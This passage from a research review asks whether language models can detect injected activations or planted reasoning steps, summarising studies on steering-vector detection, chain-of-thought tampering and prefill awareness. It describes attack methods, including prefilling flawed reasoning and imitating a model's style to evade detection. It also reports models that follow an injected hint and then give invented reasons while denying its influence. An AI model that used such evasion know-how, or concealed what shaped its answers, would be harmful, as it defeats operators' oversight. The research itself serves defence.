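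The base version of Gemma reported an injection on about 40% of trials, whether or not there was one, and its gates were much less responsive to the vectors. In OLMo-3.1 32B, the ability to tell injected trials from normal ones first appeared after direct preference optimisation. After the preceding imitation stage, the model reported injections more often on normal trials than on injected ones.

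Preference optimisation seems to work because it compares better answers with worse ones. When Macar and colleagues trained the imitation-stage model on preference pairs, its detection rate exceeded its false-alarm rate by 14.4 percentage points. Shuffling the preferences reduced this difference to 0.6 points. Training only on the preferred answers left the false-alarm rate 13.5 points higher than the detection rate. By contrast, G. and Lindsey found that a closely related OLMo model already had lower entropy on its own text after the imitation stage, at least in the assistant's turn, so the two abilities probably have different origins.

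Post-training also seems to make models less likely to report what they detect. Macar and colleagues removed the direction responsible for refusals from Gemma's activations. At a lower injection strength, this raised detection from 10.8% to 63.8% and false alarms from 0% to 7.3%. A separate vector, trained to encourage accurate reports, raised detection by about 75 percentage points on new concepts without causing false alarms.

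### Anomaly detection and introspection

Singh and colleagues argue that these experiments may show only that models notice when something is unusual. In Lindsey's design, altering the model's activations always puts it in an unusual state, and it is in such a state only when they are altered, so a correct "yes" can't show whether the model detected the intervention or just that something was unusual.

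They separated the two by adding trials in which the prompt pushed the model towards a concept without any change to its activations. Four open models often reported these as injections, even when told to distinguish between the two. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found something similar when they falsely told Qwen that they had altered its weights. Qwen detected the vectors about as well as when they described the intervention correctly.

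Noticing that something is odd might be enough for a defence, provided it happens when text is foreign and not otherwise. Singh and colleagues' result makes such selectivity less likely. The zero false-alarm rates come from control trials that contain nothing unusual, but an ordinary chain of thought often contains something unusual, which could trigger the same report.

*A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection* (Zou, Sun and colleagues, September 2026) introduced a harder task in response. The researchers give the model ten labelled words and add a vector at one of them or at none. The model has to give the label of the affected word or answer "none". The researchers score only the first token of the answer, so the model can't use its own output as a clue and they don't need another model to judge the answer.

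| Model | Named the affected word | Answered "none" when there was no vector |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 54.5% | 89.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44.3% | 62.8% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 66.0% | 87.8% |

Guessing among the ten words would be right 10% of the time, so the models had information about where the change was. A general tendency to say "yes" can't explain this. Random vectors of the same size did not work, nor did putting the concept's name in the text at that position. But Zou and colleagues had selected the 300 concepts that worked best in earlier trials, so accuracy on arbitrary concepts would probably be lower. The false-alarm rates, between about 11% and 37%, are far too high for checking every step of a chain.

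The researchers found that 32 attention heads in the middle layers influenced whether the model reported a change, and one or two heads in a later layer helped select the position. They then gave the two groups conflicting information by copying their outputs from trials with vectors at different positions. The models named the position indicated by the later heads on 38% to 40% of trials and the one indicated by the middle-layer heads on 3% to 5%.

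Zou and colleagues hold that anomaly detection can also be introspection. They count a report of an anomaly as introspective if the internal change affects the report without going through the model's written output, and if the report is more than a direct translation of that change into words. Singh and colleagues are stricter and require evidence that the network represents its own states as such, through a process that researchers can separate from the one doing the task. Lindsey acknowledges not having demonstrated such a representation directly.

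The disagreement is therefore partly about what counts as introspection. The models Zou and colleagues tested could often locate the change, which makes a vague sense of oddity less plausible as a full explanation. But the researchers did not repeat the trials in which a prompt creates the unusual state, so the concern about false alarms remains.

### Training a model to detect changes

Training can make models much better at detecting concept injection. *Steering Awareness* (Rivera and Africa, 2025) trained seven open models on 500 concepts and tested them on 121 new ones. Qwen 2.5 32B's detection rate rose from 7.9% to 95.5%, and it named the right concept 71.2% of the time. Llama 3 8B reached only 43.3%. None of the models raised a false alarm in 125 normal trials.

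Rivera and Africa explain why detection should be learnable with a formula from signal detection. It assumes that activations vary from prompt to prompt according to a normal distribution. An ideal detector subtracts the activations expected for the current prompt and looks for the added vector in what remains. How clearly the vector stands out is:

SNR = *α*√(**v**ᵀ**Σ**⁻¹**v**)

Here **v** is the vector, *α* is the strength at which the researchers add it, and **Σ** describes how much activations normally vary in each direction. Suppose **v** has length 1 and *α* is 4. If activations normally vary along **v** with a standard deviation of 1, the signal-to-noise ratio is 4. If the standard deviation is 4, the ratio is only 1, and the same change is much harder to notice. The detector is a comparator in that it compares the actual state with an expected one. A real network has to learn to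 approximate both the expected state and its normal variation.

The trained models detected mainly the kind of vector they had seen in training. Rivera and Africa used other methods to make vectors of the same size and measured how closely their directions matched those from the training method, on a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means at right angles. Gemma 2 9B detected 91% of the vectors from a method with a similarity of 0.86, but only 1% from one with a similarity of 0.29. Anyone who knew how the developers had trained the detector could probably evade it by using a different method.

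Training also damaged other abilities. Gemma's score on a set of school mathematics problems fell from 82.8% to 13.0%. Reducing the effect of the training to 70% of full strength raised the score to 66.5% but lowered detection from 95% to 77%. The Qwen models' other abilities declined less.

Detecting a vector did not help the models resist it. Rivera and Africa asked five models 150 factual questions while adding vectors that pushed the models towards particular wrong answers. All five gave those answers more often after detection training than before, and Gemma's rate rose from 14.1% to 39.6%. This was partly because strong vectors made the untrained models produce nonsense, which did not count as the intended wrong answer, while the trained models stayed fluent. Rivera and Africa suggest that the network uses the detection signal to produce a report but not to correct the activations that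 determine its answer.

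## Reasoning models asked whether their chains of thought were edited

An intruder who plants a reasoning step edits the text a model reads rather than its activations, so the most direct test of the proposed defence is to edit a chain of thought and ask the model whether it was edited. Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026) ran this test on four open-weight reasoning models in *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*. The models mostly did only a little better than guessing, and were no better at spotting edits to their own reasoning than to another model's.

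### Six kinds of edit

The four models were GPT-OSS-120B, Kimi K2.5, DeepSeek V3.2 and the thinking version of Qwen3 235B. They worked on three benchmarks: 198 graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond), 200 questions from a broader multiple-choice test (MMLU-Pro) and the 30 problems of AIME 2025, an American mathematics competition. For each problem, the researchers edited a model's chain of thought in one of six ways, using different edits for different tests.

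| Edit | Verdict after reasoning | Verdict with half the reasoning still to write | Finding the edited step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insert one irrelevant step | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Substitute another model's reasoning | Yes | Yes | No |
| Delete the last half | Yes | No | No |
| Paraphrase all the reasoning supplied | No | Yes | No |
| Delete one step | No | No | Yes |
| Paraphrase one step | No | No | Yes |

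The irrelevant step was always the same sentence, about the Amazon rainforest and the climate.

To get a verdict after reasoning, the researchers prefilled a complete chain of thought, told the model that someone had access to it and might or might not have changed it, and asked whether it had been changed, yes or no. To get a verdict during reasoning, they prefilled only the first half and asked the model to finish the reasoning, point out any signs of tampering as it went, and give a verdict along with its answer.

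Half of the chains in these two tests were untouched, so a model that always answered "yes" would score 50%. This precaution matters because models tend to say yes when asked whether they detected an intervention, as Cetoli (2026) notes in *Sleight of Word Benchmark*.

### Accuracy near chance

In early trials without a warning, the models' accuracy was at chance. They made no comment when half of the chain was missing or when all of it came from another model. With a warning, accuracy was usually modestly above 50%, but the difference was often not statistically significant. On the science questions and MMLU-Pro, most results were not significantly better than chance even when the last half of the chain had been removed. The models did best with the rainforest sentence and on the competition problems, and none of the four consistently did better than the others.

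A result that isn't significant doesn't rule out a weak ability to detect edits. With 200 questions, the standard error at 50% is about 3.5 percentage points, so any accuracy up to about 57% would not differ significantly from chance. With 30 problems, the limit is about 68%. But a weak ability would be a poor defence, since a model could reach 57% by catching 30% of the altered chains and wrongly flagging 16% of the untouched ones.

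Detecting that the second half of a chain of thought was deleted is harder for a predictive check than it looks, because the model wrote every remaining step. The only surprise is that the reasoning stops early, so a comparator would have to catch the deletion at that point.

Even the unedited chains may have been a slightly poor fit for the instructions. In the published instructions for the verdict after reasoning, the model's only task was to judge whether the chain had been modified, but the prefilled chain was an attempt to solve the problem. A model following those instructions would probably have written something else. A very sensitive predictive check might therefore have flagged every chain, edited or not, and scored 50%.

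Verdicts during reasoning were no more accurate than verdicts afterwards in most of the comparable cases, and some were below 50%. Napa and colleagues suggest this is because models are worse at following instructions in their chains of thought than in their answers. *Reasoning Models Struggle to Control their Chains of Thought* provides independent evidence, reporting that Claude Sonnet 4.5 complied only 5% of the time with instructions such as reasoning about a genetics problem without using the word "chromosome". But Napa and colleagues scored the verdict in the final output, so a model that noticed an edit and failed to mention it while reasoning could still have reported it at the end. Poor instruction-following therefore explains the low scores only if models need to write a suspicion down to remember it.

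### Edits to another model's reasoning

If a model uses predictions of its own behaviour to find edits, it should do better on its own chains of thought than on another model's, which would be a form of privileged access. It should do equally well on both if it only checks for things that make no sense.

Napa and colleagues tested this by prefilling each model with a different model's chain of thought for the same problem. They told it that another model had written the chain and that someone might have modified it. In half of the trials, they had deleted the last half of the chain or inserted the rainforest sentence. On MMLU-Pro, no model's accuracy differed significantly between its own chains and other models' chains. GPT-OSS-120B and Kimi K2.5 were slightly more accurate on other models' chains for both kinds of edit. In other results, DeepSeek V3.2 was much better at finding the inserted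 sentence in another model's reasoning than in its own.

This is direct evidence against the proposed defence, at least in models not trained for the task. But with 200 questions in each condition, a difference of less than about 10 percentage points would usually not be significant, so a small advantage could have gone unnoticed. Self-knowledge would also have helped little in detecting these edits, because a reader doesn't need to know the author's habits to see that a sentence about the rainforest is out of place in a solution to a chemistry problem.

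Substituting another model's reasoning is a better test of self-knowledge, because the substituted chain may be sensible and differ only in who wrote it. Accuracy on this test was also close to chance. When Qwen3 did catch a substitution, its published explanations pointed to mistakes in the reasoning. In one case the labels of the answer options were mixed up, and in another the reasoning led to one option but the chain named a different one. Qwen3 had checked the reasoning against the question, which would have exposed the same mistakes in its own work.

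### Finding the edited step

In another experiment, Napa and colleagues edited one step in every chain, told the model what kind of edit they had made, and asked where it was. On MMLU-Pro, accuracy at locating the rainforest sentence ranged from 42.5% (GPT-OSS-120B) to 89.5% (Qwen3). For a deleted or paraphrased step, accuracy was in the low single digits for all four models.

The rare successes show what clues were available. Kimi K2.5 found one deletion because the chain went through answer options A to I but skipped H. It found one paraphrase because the chain explained every other option with the phrase "This means" and the new step did not. A predictive self-model should pick up stylistic clues of this kind, but the models could hardly ever use them.

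An inserted step was much harder to notice when it was relevant to the problem. In the test where models had half their reasoning still to write and only had to say whether it had been edited, the researchers replaced the rainforest sentence with one that a language model had written to fit the problem without following from the previous step. Accuracy fell to well below 50% for every model. A model that always answered "no" would score 50% on an even mix of edited and untouched chains, so either the models flagged more untouched chains than edited ones, or this comparison included few untouched chains. Either way, the models gave almost no useful warning about relevant steps, which are the kind an attacker would choose.

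Cywiński, Bussmann and colleagues had reported a similar pattern in *Current LLMs seem to rarely detect CoT tampering*, a blog post from November 2025. As Napa and colleagues summarise it, the informal study involved editing the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B on mathematics problems. The models rarely flagged the edits, but were more likely to notice one that contradicted their instructions or affected a decision. The content of a step again seems to have mattered more than who wrote it.

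### Closed models, training and silent signals

Napa and colleagues couldn't test the closed models they expected to do best, because the providers don't allow users to prefill a chain of thought. Saffarini's *Decorative Chain-of-Thought* gives indirect evidence about eleven closed Claude and GPT models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5. Saffarini inserted an error into a reasoning trace, for instance by changing a number or reversing a logical step, and then asked the models whether the trace contained an error. They reported one 4.1% of the time with a hint and 1.5% without. The question was about errors rather than signs of another author, but a model that misses an error can't use it as evidence of tampering.

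Models found errors much more reliably in other tests. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on their Chain-of-Thought?* (von Recum, Girrbach and Akata, 2026) used a benchmark that asks for the first wrong step in a solution. OpenAI's o3 found it between 64% and 92% of the time, depending on the task, while the older GPT-4 managed 17% to 62%. Layout may account for part of the gap. Saffarini found that when traces followed a fixed "Step 1, Step 2" template, apparent detection rose above 95%, because the models could spot the altered string without following the argument. Real chains of thought are long and untidy, so the lower figures are probably the better guide for a defence.

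Nobody trained the models in Napa and colleagues' study to detect edits. Training might help, as it helped models detect added vectors in Rivera and Africa's experiments.

The study also relied entirely on what models reported, and a network may respond to foreign text without reporting it, as Llama did. Cetoli tested 19 open models using a program that replaced every "the" with an unrelated word, such as "scarf", while the model was writing its answer. In the tokens after a swap, average surprisal was 0.06 to 0.54 nats higher than in the model's normal answers. Yet the models said that a word had been substituted in fewer than one reply in a thousand. Models that remarked on the odd word often called it a typo or a joke of their own. The rise in surprisal doesn't show that the networks recognised the words as foreign, since nonsense makes any text harder to continue. But a program reading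 the probabilities could have used the rise to help detect swaps that the replies almost never revealed.

### Recovering from a disturbed step

A model that can't tell that a reasoning step isn't its own may still resist being misled by it. Von Recum and colleagues measured this resistance in nine open-weight reasoning models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. They interrupted each model's own chain of thought at one of five points, from 10% to 90% of the way through, altered it and let the model continue.

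The researchers used seven alterations. Two were meant to be harmless: a correct step written by another language model, and a paraphrase of all the reasoning so far. Two added noise, either random characters or a paragraph from Wikipedia. The other three were a wrong step, an invented mathematical fact, and the opening of a chain of thought on an unrelated topic. The problems came from mathematics, science and logic, and the researchers kept only those that every model had already solved.

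A model counted as robust to an altered chain if at least five of eight sampled continuations reached the right answer. Most scores were close to 100%, although the smallest model did worse. The two strongest models stayed above 99% even after five successive wrong steps, separated by some of the model's own reasoning.

The five-out-of-eight rule makes the models look somewhat safer than they are. Even if each continuation had a 10% chance of being wrong, about 99.5% of problems would pass.

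Models often reacted to a foreign step by expressing doubt, such as with "Wait". Von Recum and colleagues had a language model classify the 20 sentences after each alteration. In unaltered reasoning, 15.3% of sentences expressed doubt. The rate jumped after every kind of alteration except the paraphrase and returned to normal within about five sentences. After the Wikipedia paragraph, for example, one model wrote that the text was about slavery and the Civil War, while its problem was about a two-digit number.

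Expressions of doubt would be a poor test of authorship, although they look a little like a comparator's alarm. Doubt appears in about one sentence in seven even when nobody has interfered. It also rose least after harmless alterations, including a correct step written by another model. One model responded to such a step with "Wait, actually, that's correct" and carried on.

The paraphrase had the opposite effect and reduced accuracy the most consistently. It kept the content but removed much of the hesitation, leaving doubt in only 6.8% of the rewritten sentences. The models then adopted the confident style, expressing doubt in 7.6% of the sentences they wrote next. When the paraphrase came early, four models wrote chains about 60% shorter than before. An intruder could therefore weaken a model's self-checking without inserting any false statements.

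A further test showed directly how much authorship mattered by having a second model take over after the chain of thought was altered. The figures are the percentages of problems that passed the five-out-of-eight rule.

| Model that wrote the chain | Continued by QwQ-32B | Continued by R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Continued by R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 99.3 | 93.8 | 67.1 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 98.4 | 94.0 | 67.5 |
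| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 97.1 | 90.8 | 65.3 |

The score differed by more than 30 percentage points between the weakest and strongest models continuing the reasoning, but by at most 3.2 points when the author of the earlier reasoning changed. Recovery depended on how well a model could solve the problem, and hardly at all on whether it had written the earlier reasoning itself.

Recovery also takes extra computation, so an intruder can make a model do more work even without changing its answer. After the Wikipedia paragraph, the models' reasoning was between 53% and 665% longer than the original, not counting the inserted text.

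### Following a hint and not admitting it

Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, found far less resistance. They asked three open models 50 questions that called for lists, such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. Each question had an item that the models nearly always included, such as Einstein for the scientists. The researchers then began the model's chain of thought with a hint to leave that item out. Extreme hints gave hatred of humans as the reason, while plausible hints gave a milder reason, such as pseudoscientific groups having co-opted Einstein's name.

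Afterwards, the researchers asked the model why it had not mentioned the item. Another language model judged whether the explanation acknowledged the hint's influence.

| Model | Item listed, no hint | Item listed, extreme hint | Item listed, plausible hint | Admitted extreme hint | Admitted plausible hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.7% | 26.4% | 43.6% | 5.1% | 35.3% |
| Qwen3 235B | 99.8% | 8.1% | 7.1% | 17.9% | 70.9% |
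| Qwen3 8B | 99.6% | 7.8% | 13.9% | 1.0% | 14.2% |

When the models didn't admit the influence, they gave other reasons. One was that they had preferred scientists who did most of their work in the 20th century, though Einstein also fits that description.

Hao and colleagues included a control in which the hint gave an obvious factual reason for an omission, such as that Newton lived in an earlier century. The models gave that reason more than 95% of the time, which shows that the judge could recognise an admission. The models may not have been consulting their earlier reasoning, though, because they could have explained Newton's absence without it. Some replies did refer to the contents of the "think" section, so the hint was visible to the models at least some of the time.

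The admission rates are also hard to compare between models. The researchers report 30,000 follow-up answers, the same as the total number of trials with a hint. If they asked the follow-up question in every such trial, DeepSeek-R1 often had to explain why it had left out an item it had listed. Its admission rate among the trials where it followed the hint would then be higher than the table suggests.

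The definition of an admission is a more serious problem for a defence against injected reasoning. A reply counted only if it repeated the hint's reason and attributed it to the model's own decision. In the most candid reply that counted, the model confessed to writing an emotionally charged instruction to avoid Einstein and called this "a critical error on my part", but the researchers had written that instruction. A model that correctly replied that somebody else had inserted the hint would not have met the definition. The experiment therefore measures whether models admit to reasoning they acted on.

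The position of the hint affected whom the models held responsible. In a small case study, the researchers put the same hint in three places. When it was in the user's message, the model attributed the request to the user. When it was in the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions), the model referred to "the assistant's think section". The model used the first person, treating the hint as something "I should" do, only when it was in the chain of thought. This fits Li and colleagues' finding that models treat whatever appears in the assistant's role as their own.

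### Why one study found recovery and the other compliance

The problems in von Recum and colleagues' study had right answers, which the models had already shown they could find. A model that kept working on such a problem would tend to reach a result that contradicted the false step, and it could correct the step without suspecting that someone had inserted it. In the other study, the models were asked for five great scientists, and a list without Einstein is consistent with that request, so further reasoning gave them little reason to reject the hint. They also couldn't check the hint as they could a false step in a calculation, because it was a decision about what to write.

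The experiments also differed in where the foreign text appeared. Von Recum and colleagues changed a model's chain of thought after it had begun, usually leaving the earlier steps in place. Hao and colleagues put their hint at the start, before the model had reasoned about the question.

Models seem particularly vulnerable to text injected at the start of their reasoning, even on problems with a right answer. Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?*, tested models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, on mathematics, science and coding problems. The larger models almost always recognised the mismatch when shown a problem and a chain of thought about a different one. When their own reasoning began with the same text, they tended to carry on with the wrong problem. In the worst case, accuracy fell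 by 92% of its original value.

Larger models did worse than smaller ones when the inserted text was short. Yang and colleagues read 30 of the 70-billion-parameter model's failures, and in 28 of them the model had followed the inserted text. In 29 of the 30 it re-examined its work at least once, but it checked only the current line of reasoning and never detected that it was solving the wrong problem. An added instruction to look for mistakes made almost no difference.

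Von Recum and colleagues regard this set-up as less realistic than theirs because it doesn't use the model's own reasoning. But it is the realistic case for an intruder who can prefill a chain from its first word. Their results also suggest that early insertions are dangerous. On logic problems, they tried adding "Wait" after each alteration. When the alteration was an unrelated opening inserted a tenth of the way through the chain, this raised the share of problems that passed by 20.5 percentage points, so the models must have been failing many of them without it. For later insertions, the gain was between 7 and 11 points.

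The three studies also used different measures. Von Recum and colleagues and Yang and colleagues measured resistance by counting correct answers. Hao and colleagues measured it by whether the item stayed on the list, and measured candour separately. None of these measures is the detection rate that Napa and colleagues measured. A model can recover from a step it never identified as foreign, and Yang and colleagues' models could identify a useless line of thought without being able to leave it.

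### Training models to recover from flawed reasoning

If models resist foreign steps by judging their content, developers can try to strengthen that judgement directly. *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking* (Peng, Chen et al., 2025) does this with a method called RECAP.

They first showed that models readily follow reasoning taken from another model. On 313 harmful requests, four models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 gave safe replies 58.4% of the time on average. When the researchers started each model's reasoning with 200 words from a less safe model, the average fell to 37.1%. Reasoning from a safer model raised the percentage for most models. In mathematics, 200 words from a stronger model raised the smallest model's accuracy from 77.8% to 91.2%.

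RECAP uses reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out replies and training makes the highly rewarded ones more likely. For half of the safety-related prompts, the researchers prefilled the chain of thought with about 500 words of bad reasoning, which led towards compliance for harmful requests and towards refusal for harmless ones. The reward depended only on the prompt and the final response, so the model had to abandon the prefilled reasoning to do well. Training applied only to the text the model wrote after the prefill.

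The table gives results for the version with 8 billion parameters. "Ordinary training" means reinforcement learning on the same prompts without the flawed prefixes.

| Test | Before training | Ordinary training | RECAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe replies to harmful requests | 57.8 | 96.8 | 99.7 |
| The same, with flawed reasoning prefilled | 45.1 | 79.2 | 98.7 |
| Helpfulness on harmless requests that sound harmful | 90.4 | 78.0 | 91.9 |

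The protection held under stronger attacks. When the researchers replaced the whole chain of thought, leaving the model to write only the final answer, the RECAP model still gave safe replies 98.1% of the time, compared with 70.3% after ordinary training. When they inserted the flawed reasoning three times, with an instruction to start afresh before the second and third insertions, the RECAP model's score fell only to 97.4%.

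These results are much better than any study has obtained by asking models about tampering, and RECAP achieves them without regard to who wrote the reasoning. The flawed text in training came from a different model than the text in the tests, and another experiment found that text from an unrelated family of models worked equally well. The RECAP model's self-questioning also didn't seem tied to the point where the inserted text ended. In 68.9% of cases, it first questioned its reasoning after writing more than a quarter of its continuation. It had become more critical of bad reasoning in general, including its own. On jailbreak prompts with no inserted reasoning, it questioned itself in 74.2% of replies, compared with 43.9% after ordinary training.

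When Peng and colleagues trained the model with safe reasoning prefilled instead, it ended up less safe than with no prefilling, apparently because it could earn the reward by continuing the reasoning it was given. Prefilling flawed reasoning on every safety prompt worked less well than prefilling it on half of them, because the model got no practice at starting safely on its own.

Unlike an authorship check, this kind of defence lets a model use a correct step whoever wrote it, but it does not warn the operator that someone has been writing in the model's context. It also depends on the model recognising bad reasoning. When a request is harmful, the model can compare where the reasoning is heading with what it has learned to refuse, but it has no such standard for spotting a wrong figure in an otherwise sound calculation. Peng and colleagues used no flawed prefixes for mathematics problems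 in training, and they leave open which kinds of flawed mathematical reasoning would teach a model to recover.

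## Detection and resistance when an assistant's words are replaced

A model trained with RECAP abandons bad reasoning regardless of who wrote it, so its success isn't evidence that it can recognise text it didn't write. Testing for recognition requires inserted text whose only flaw is its origin. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, built such a test and ran it on open models and closed ones, including Claude. They measured detection and resistance on the same trials and found that each often occurred without the other.

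### Indie games or blockbusters

A model might reject inserted text in which an assistant plans to seize power because of its safety training, without considering who wrote the text. It might also reject an inserted political opinion because it knows how an assistant like Claude or Gemini usually talks. Wang and colleagues therefore used trivial preferences, such as indie or blockbuster games. GPT-5 wrote each question in seven wordings, and the researchers kept only the questions that the tested model answered the same way all seven times, so that a later change of answer was less likely to be random. Claude Opus 4.5 had 652 such preferences out of 1,527.

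The researchers inserted text in three places. They opened a block labelled as thinking and filled it with a few sentences that leaned towards one option and broke off mid-sentence. They started the answer with about 25 words that committed to an option. They also inserted a complete answer as an earlier turn and had the user ask for "one final answer".

In the main tests, the model had written the inserted text itself, in a separate conversation where it was told to argue for a particular option. The text was off-policy but probably close to the model's own style. Some insertions argued for the model's usual choice and others against it. Unless stated otherwise, the detection and resistance rates below are for insertions that argued against it.

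After the model replied, the researchers asked it whether anyone had inserted any of its earlier words. It had to answer "me" or "not me" without reasoning first. The researchers measured resistance by having GPT-5 judge whether the reply's final position departed from the inserted text. Hedging counted as a departure.

### Balanced accuracy and the hit rate

Opus 4.5 had a balanced accuracy of 67.6% at detecting altered reasoning, compared with 50% for a model that never flags anything, and resisted in 48.6% of trials. It never flagged an untouched reply, so its correct-rejection rate was 100% and its hit rate must have been 2 × 67.6 − 100 = 35.2%. The hit rate was also about 35% for an altered start of the answer, but only 9% for an altered earlier turn, which gives a balanced accuracy of about 54.5%.

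The lack of false alarms is encouraging for a defence but not conclusive. If Opus judged one untouched reply for each of its 652 questions, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 0.5%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, about 60% of chains with 200 clean steps would raise at least one false alarm.

Opus did much better with some changes to the prompt. In a comparison of several wordings, letting it reason before its verdict raised balanced accuracy on altered reasoning from 72% to 96%. Explaining how prefilling works and what signs to look for raised it from 72% to 86%. Under the strongest prompting, Opus detected 95% of the alterations to its reasoning. But when the researchers asked only whether it had written every word, without mentioning an attack, it did worse than with the standard question.

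With the standard question, only the three Claude models and Gemini 3 Flash did better than chance. Gemini 2.5 Flash and the three open models almost never flagged anything. This fits the near-chance results that Napa and colleagues got when they edited open models' reasoning.

### Resisting without detecting

Detection and resistance came apart in 32% to 40% of Opus's trials, depending on where the inserted text was.

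| Altered text | Flagged | Flagged but followed | Resisted but not flagged | Came apart, in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 35% | 11% | 25% | 36% |
| Start of the answer | 35% | 28% | 12% | 40% |
| Earlier turn | 9% | 4% | 28% | 32% |

When its reasoning was altered, Opus both flagged and resisted the text in about 24% of trials and did neither in 40%, so it did only one of the two in about 36%. If detection and resistance were unrelated, that last figure would have been about 50%, so they are somewhat related. Across all models, types of insertion and directions, however, the correlation between balanced accuracy and resistance was only 0.08.

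An example of each combination shows how this happens:

- **Flagged and resisted.** Opus prefers origami to knitting. When the inserted reasoning leaned towards knitting a scarf, Opus finished the sentence, chose origami anyway and later reported that some of the text was not its own.
- **Resisted but not flagged.** An inserted earlier turn chose a manicured lawn over a wildflower garden. Opus switched to the garden and explained that its first answer had "leaned toward what's conventionally valued". It then claimed to have written that first answer.
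- **Flagged but followed.** In one trial, Opus's reply seems to have kept an inserted preference for chewy gummies. When asked, Opus pointed out that it has no taste experiences and disowned the text.
- **Neither.** The inserted reasoning favoured a ceramic mug over a glass tumbler. Opus chose the mug and flagged nothing. Here the text agreed with Opus's usual preference, so there was nothing to resist.

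In the garden example, Opus invented a motive for a choice it had not made, as people did in the choice-blindness experiment. Resisting without detecting also resembles how people corrected a rotated line without noticing the rotation. But resistance here doesn't require comparing anything with a prediction, because a model that chose wildflowers in all seven wordings of a question is likely to choose them again, whatever the conversation contains. Opus resisted more often on questions where its preference was more consistent, while its detection rate stayed about the same.

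Opus sometimes flagged inserted text that it had already followed. Some of these cases arose because Opus was asked who wrote the text only after it had replied. To serve as a defence, the question would have to come before Opus acts on the text.

### Style and disagreement

To separate the effects of style and content, Wang and colleagues had four other models reword the inserted text while keeping its argument. They then estimated how much the rewording and the direction of the argument each changed the odds of detection and resistance. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen.

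Opus's odds of detecting an insertion were 4.73 times as high when another model had rewritten the text, and 1.74 times as high when the text argued against Opus's usual preference. If Opus would otherwise flag 20% of insertions, rewriting would raise this to about 54% and arguing against its preference to about 30%. The odds that Opus resisted an insertion were 32.4 times as high when the text argued against its preference, but rewriting made no clear difference once the researchers accounted for variation between questions.

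Disagreement influenced resistance most in all eight models. Style influenced detection most in the three Claude models, while Gemini 3 Flash's verdicts depended on disagreement and hardly at all on who had rewritten the text.

An intruder can remove much of the stylistic evidence by imitating a few of the model's ordinary replies, which anyone who can use the model can collect. When the researchers gave the model writing the insertions five of Opus's replies to imitate, Opus's detection rate fell from 34% to 6% for altered reasoning and to zero for the other two types of insertion. Claude Sonnet 4.5's detection rate for altered reasoning fell from 89% to 4%. Resistance also fell, but by less.

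At the other extreme, the researchers rewrote the insertions in pirate dialect, in capital letters with many exclamation marks, and in a cute internet style with stutters such as "h-hewwo". Opus flagged between 88% and 93% of these, depending on the style. DeepSeek V3 flagged none of 2,076 insertions in pirate dialect. The pirate wording must have been very unlikely under the model's normal predictions, so a program that checked surprisal would probably have caught these insertions even though the model did not.

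A separate test used 331 questions about ethics and about whether the model would endorse statements, such as ones on seeking power. Opus's resistance to altered reasoning rose from 48.7% to 86.8%, but its balanced accuracy in detecting the alterations fell from 67.2% to 52.7%. When Opus objected to the inserted text, it usually attributed it to a leading question or its own mistake. In one trial, after an inserted answer condemned someone for waking a niece for school, Opus reversed the judgement and described its "first response" as "overthinking it to an absurd degree". A strong reaction to inserted text is therefore poor evidence that a model has recognised the text as inserted.

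### The reasons Opus gave

Wang and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 sort the explanations Opus gave for 2,322 correct detections. When the start of the answer had been altered, 77% of the explanations cited a difference in voice and 57% cited claims to experiences or preferences that Opus said it doesn't have. The second reason is unreliable because Opus also makes such claims in unaltered answers, such as when it praised the way a ceramic mug feels in the hands.

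When an earlier turn had been altered, half of the explanations cited a contradiction between two parts of the text. Opus gave a similar explanation in a trial about aquariums, where the inserted reasoning leaned towards saltwater but Opus then chose freshwater in its answer. This clue exists only because Opus had resisted the inserted reasoning, which may be one reason why detection and resistance sometimes occur together. It would not help a model detect an injected step that it had followed.

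For altered reasoning, 97% of the explanations cited an odd structure, chiefly the visible thinking block, which Opus rarely writes in answer to casual questions. Closed models don't let users insert text into their native reasoning, so the researchers turned native reasoning off and put a thinking block in the visible answer. The 67.6% figure therefore doesn't measure how well Opus detects changes to its real chain of thought.

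The thinking block probably doesn't explain Opus's verdicts by itself, because the published examples of untouched replies in this condition contain thinking blocks too. If those examples are typical, flagging every thinking block would have caused many false alarms, but a balanced accuracy of 96% allows a false-alarm rate of at most 8%. Opus may have responded to something else and then named the most visible oddity. Llama's explanation about a "poetic" first sentence was similarly unreliable.

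### Warnings

Opus also did better when a system prompt warned it that someone might have inserted text. Detection rose by 24 to 28 percentage points and resistance by 17 to 45 points. But the warning also made Opus move away from its own untouched answers more often, in 12% of trials, up from 1%. In a chain of thought, the equivalent would be abandoning correct steps because they might have been inserted.

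### Success and hidden tags

Wang and colleagues also tested models on longer transcripts of attempts to fix real software bugs, other agent tasks, and everyday chats. Six models produced the transcripts, and each then judged whether it had written the assistant's side. For the Claude models, the researchers left out transcripts written by other Claude models, so the scores don't cover the hardest comparisons. The table gives balanced accuracy for a short question about authorship, followed by accuracy when the question also explained how prefilling works and listed signs of it.

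| Model | Software bugs | Other agent tasks | Chats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 80.0%, then 76.7% | 50.0%, then 73.2% | 52.3%, then 52.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 54.3%, then 86.3% | 49.3%, then 63.2% | 49.8%, then 58.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 41.0%, then 58.2% | 73.0%, then 77.7% | 74.0%, then 72.9% |

No model or wording did well on everything. Asking Opus 4.5 to reason first helped a lot with trivial preferences but reduced its accuracy on software bugs from 80.0% to 52.2%. If a model could reliably recognise its own work, its accuracy should not vary this much.

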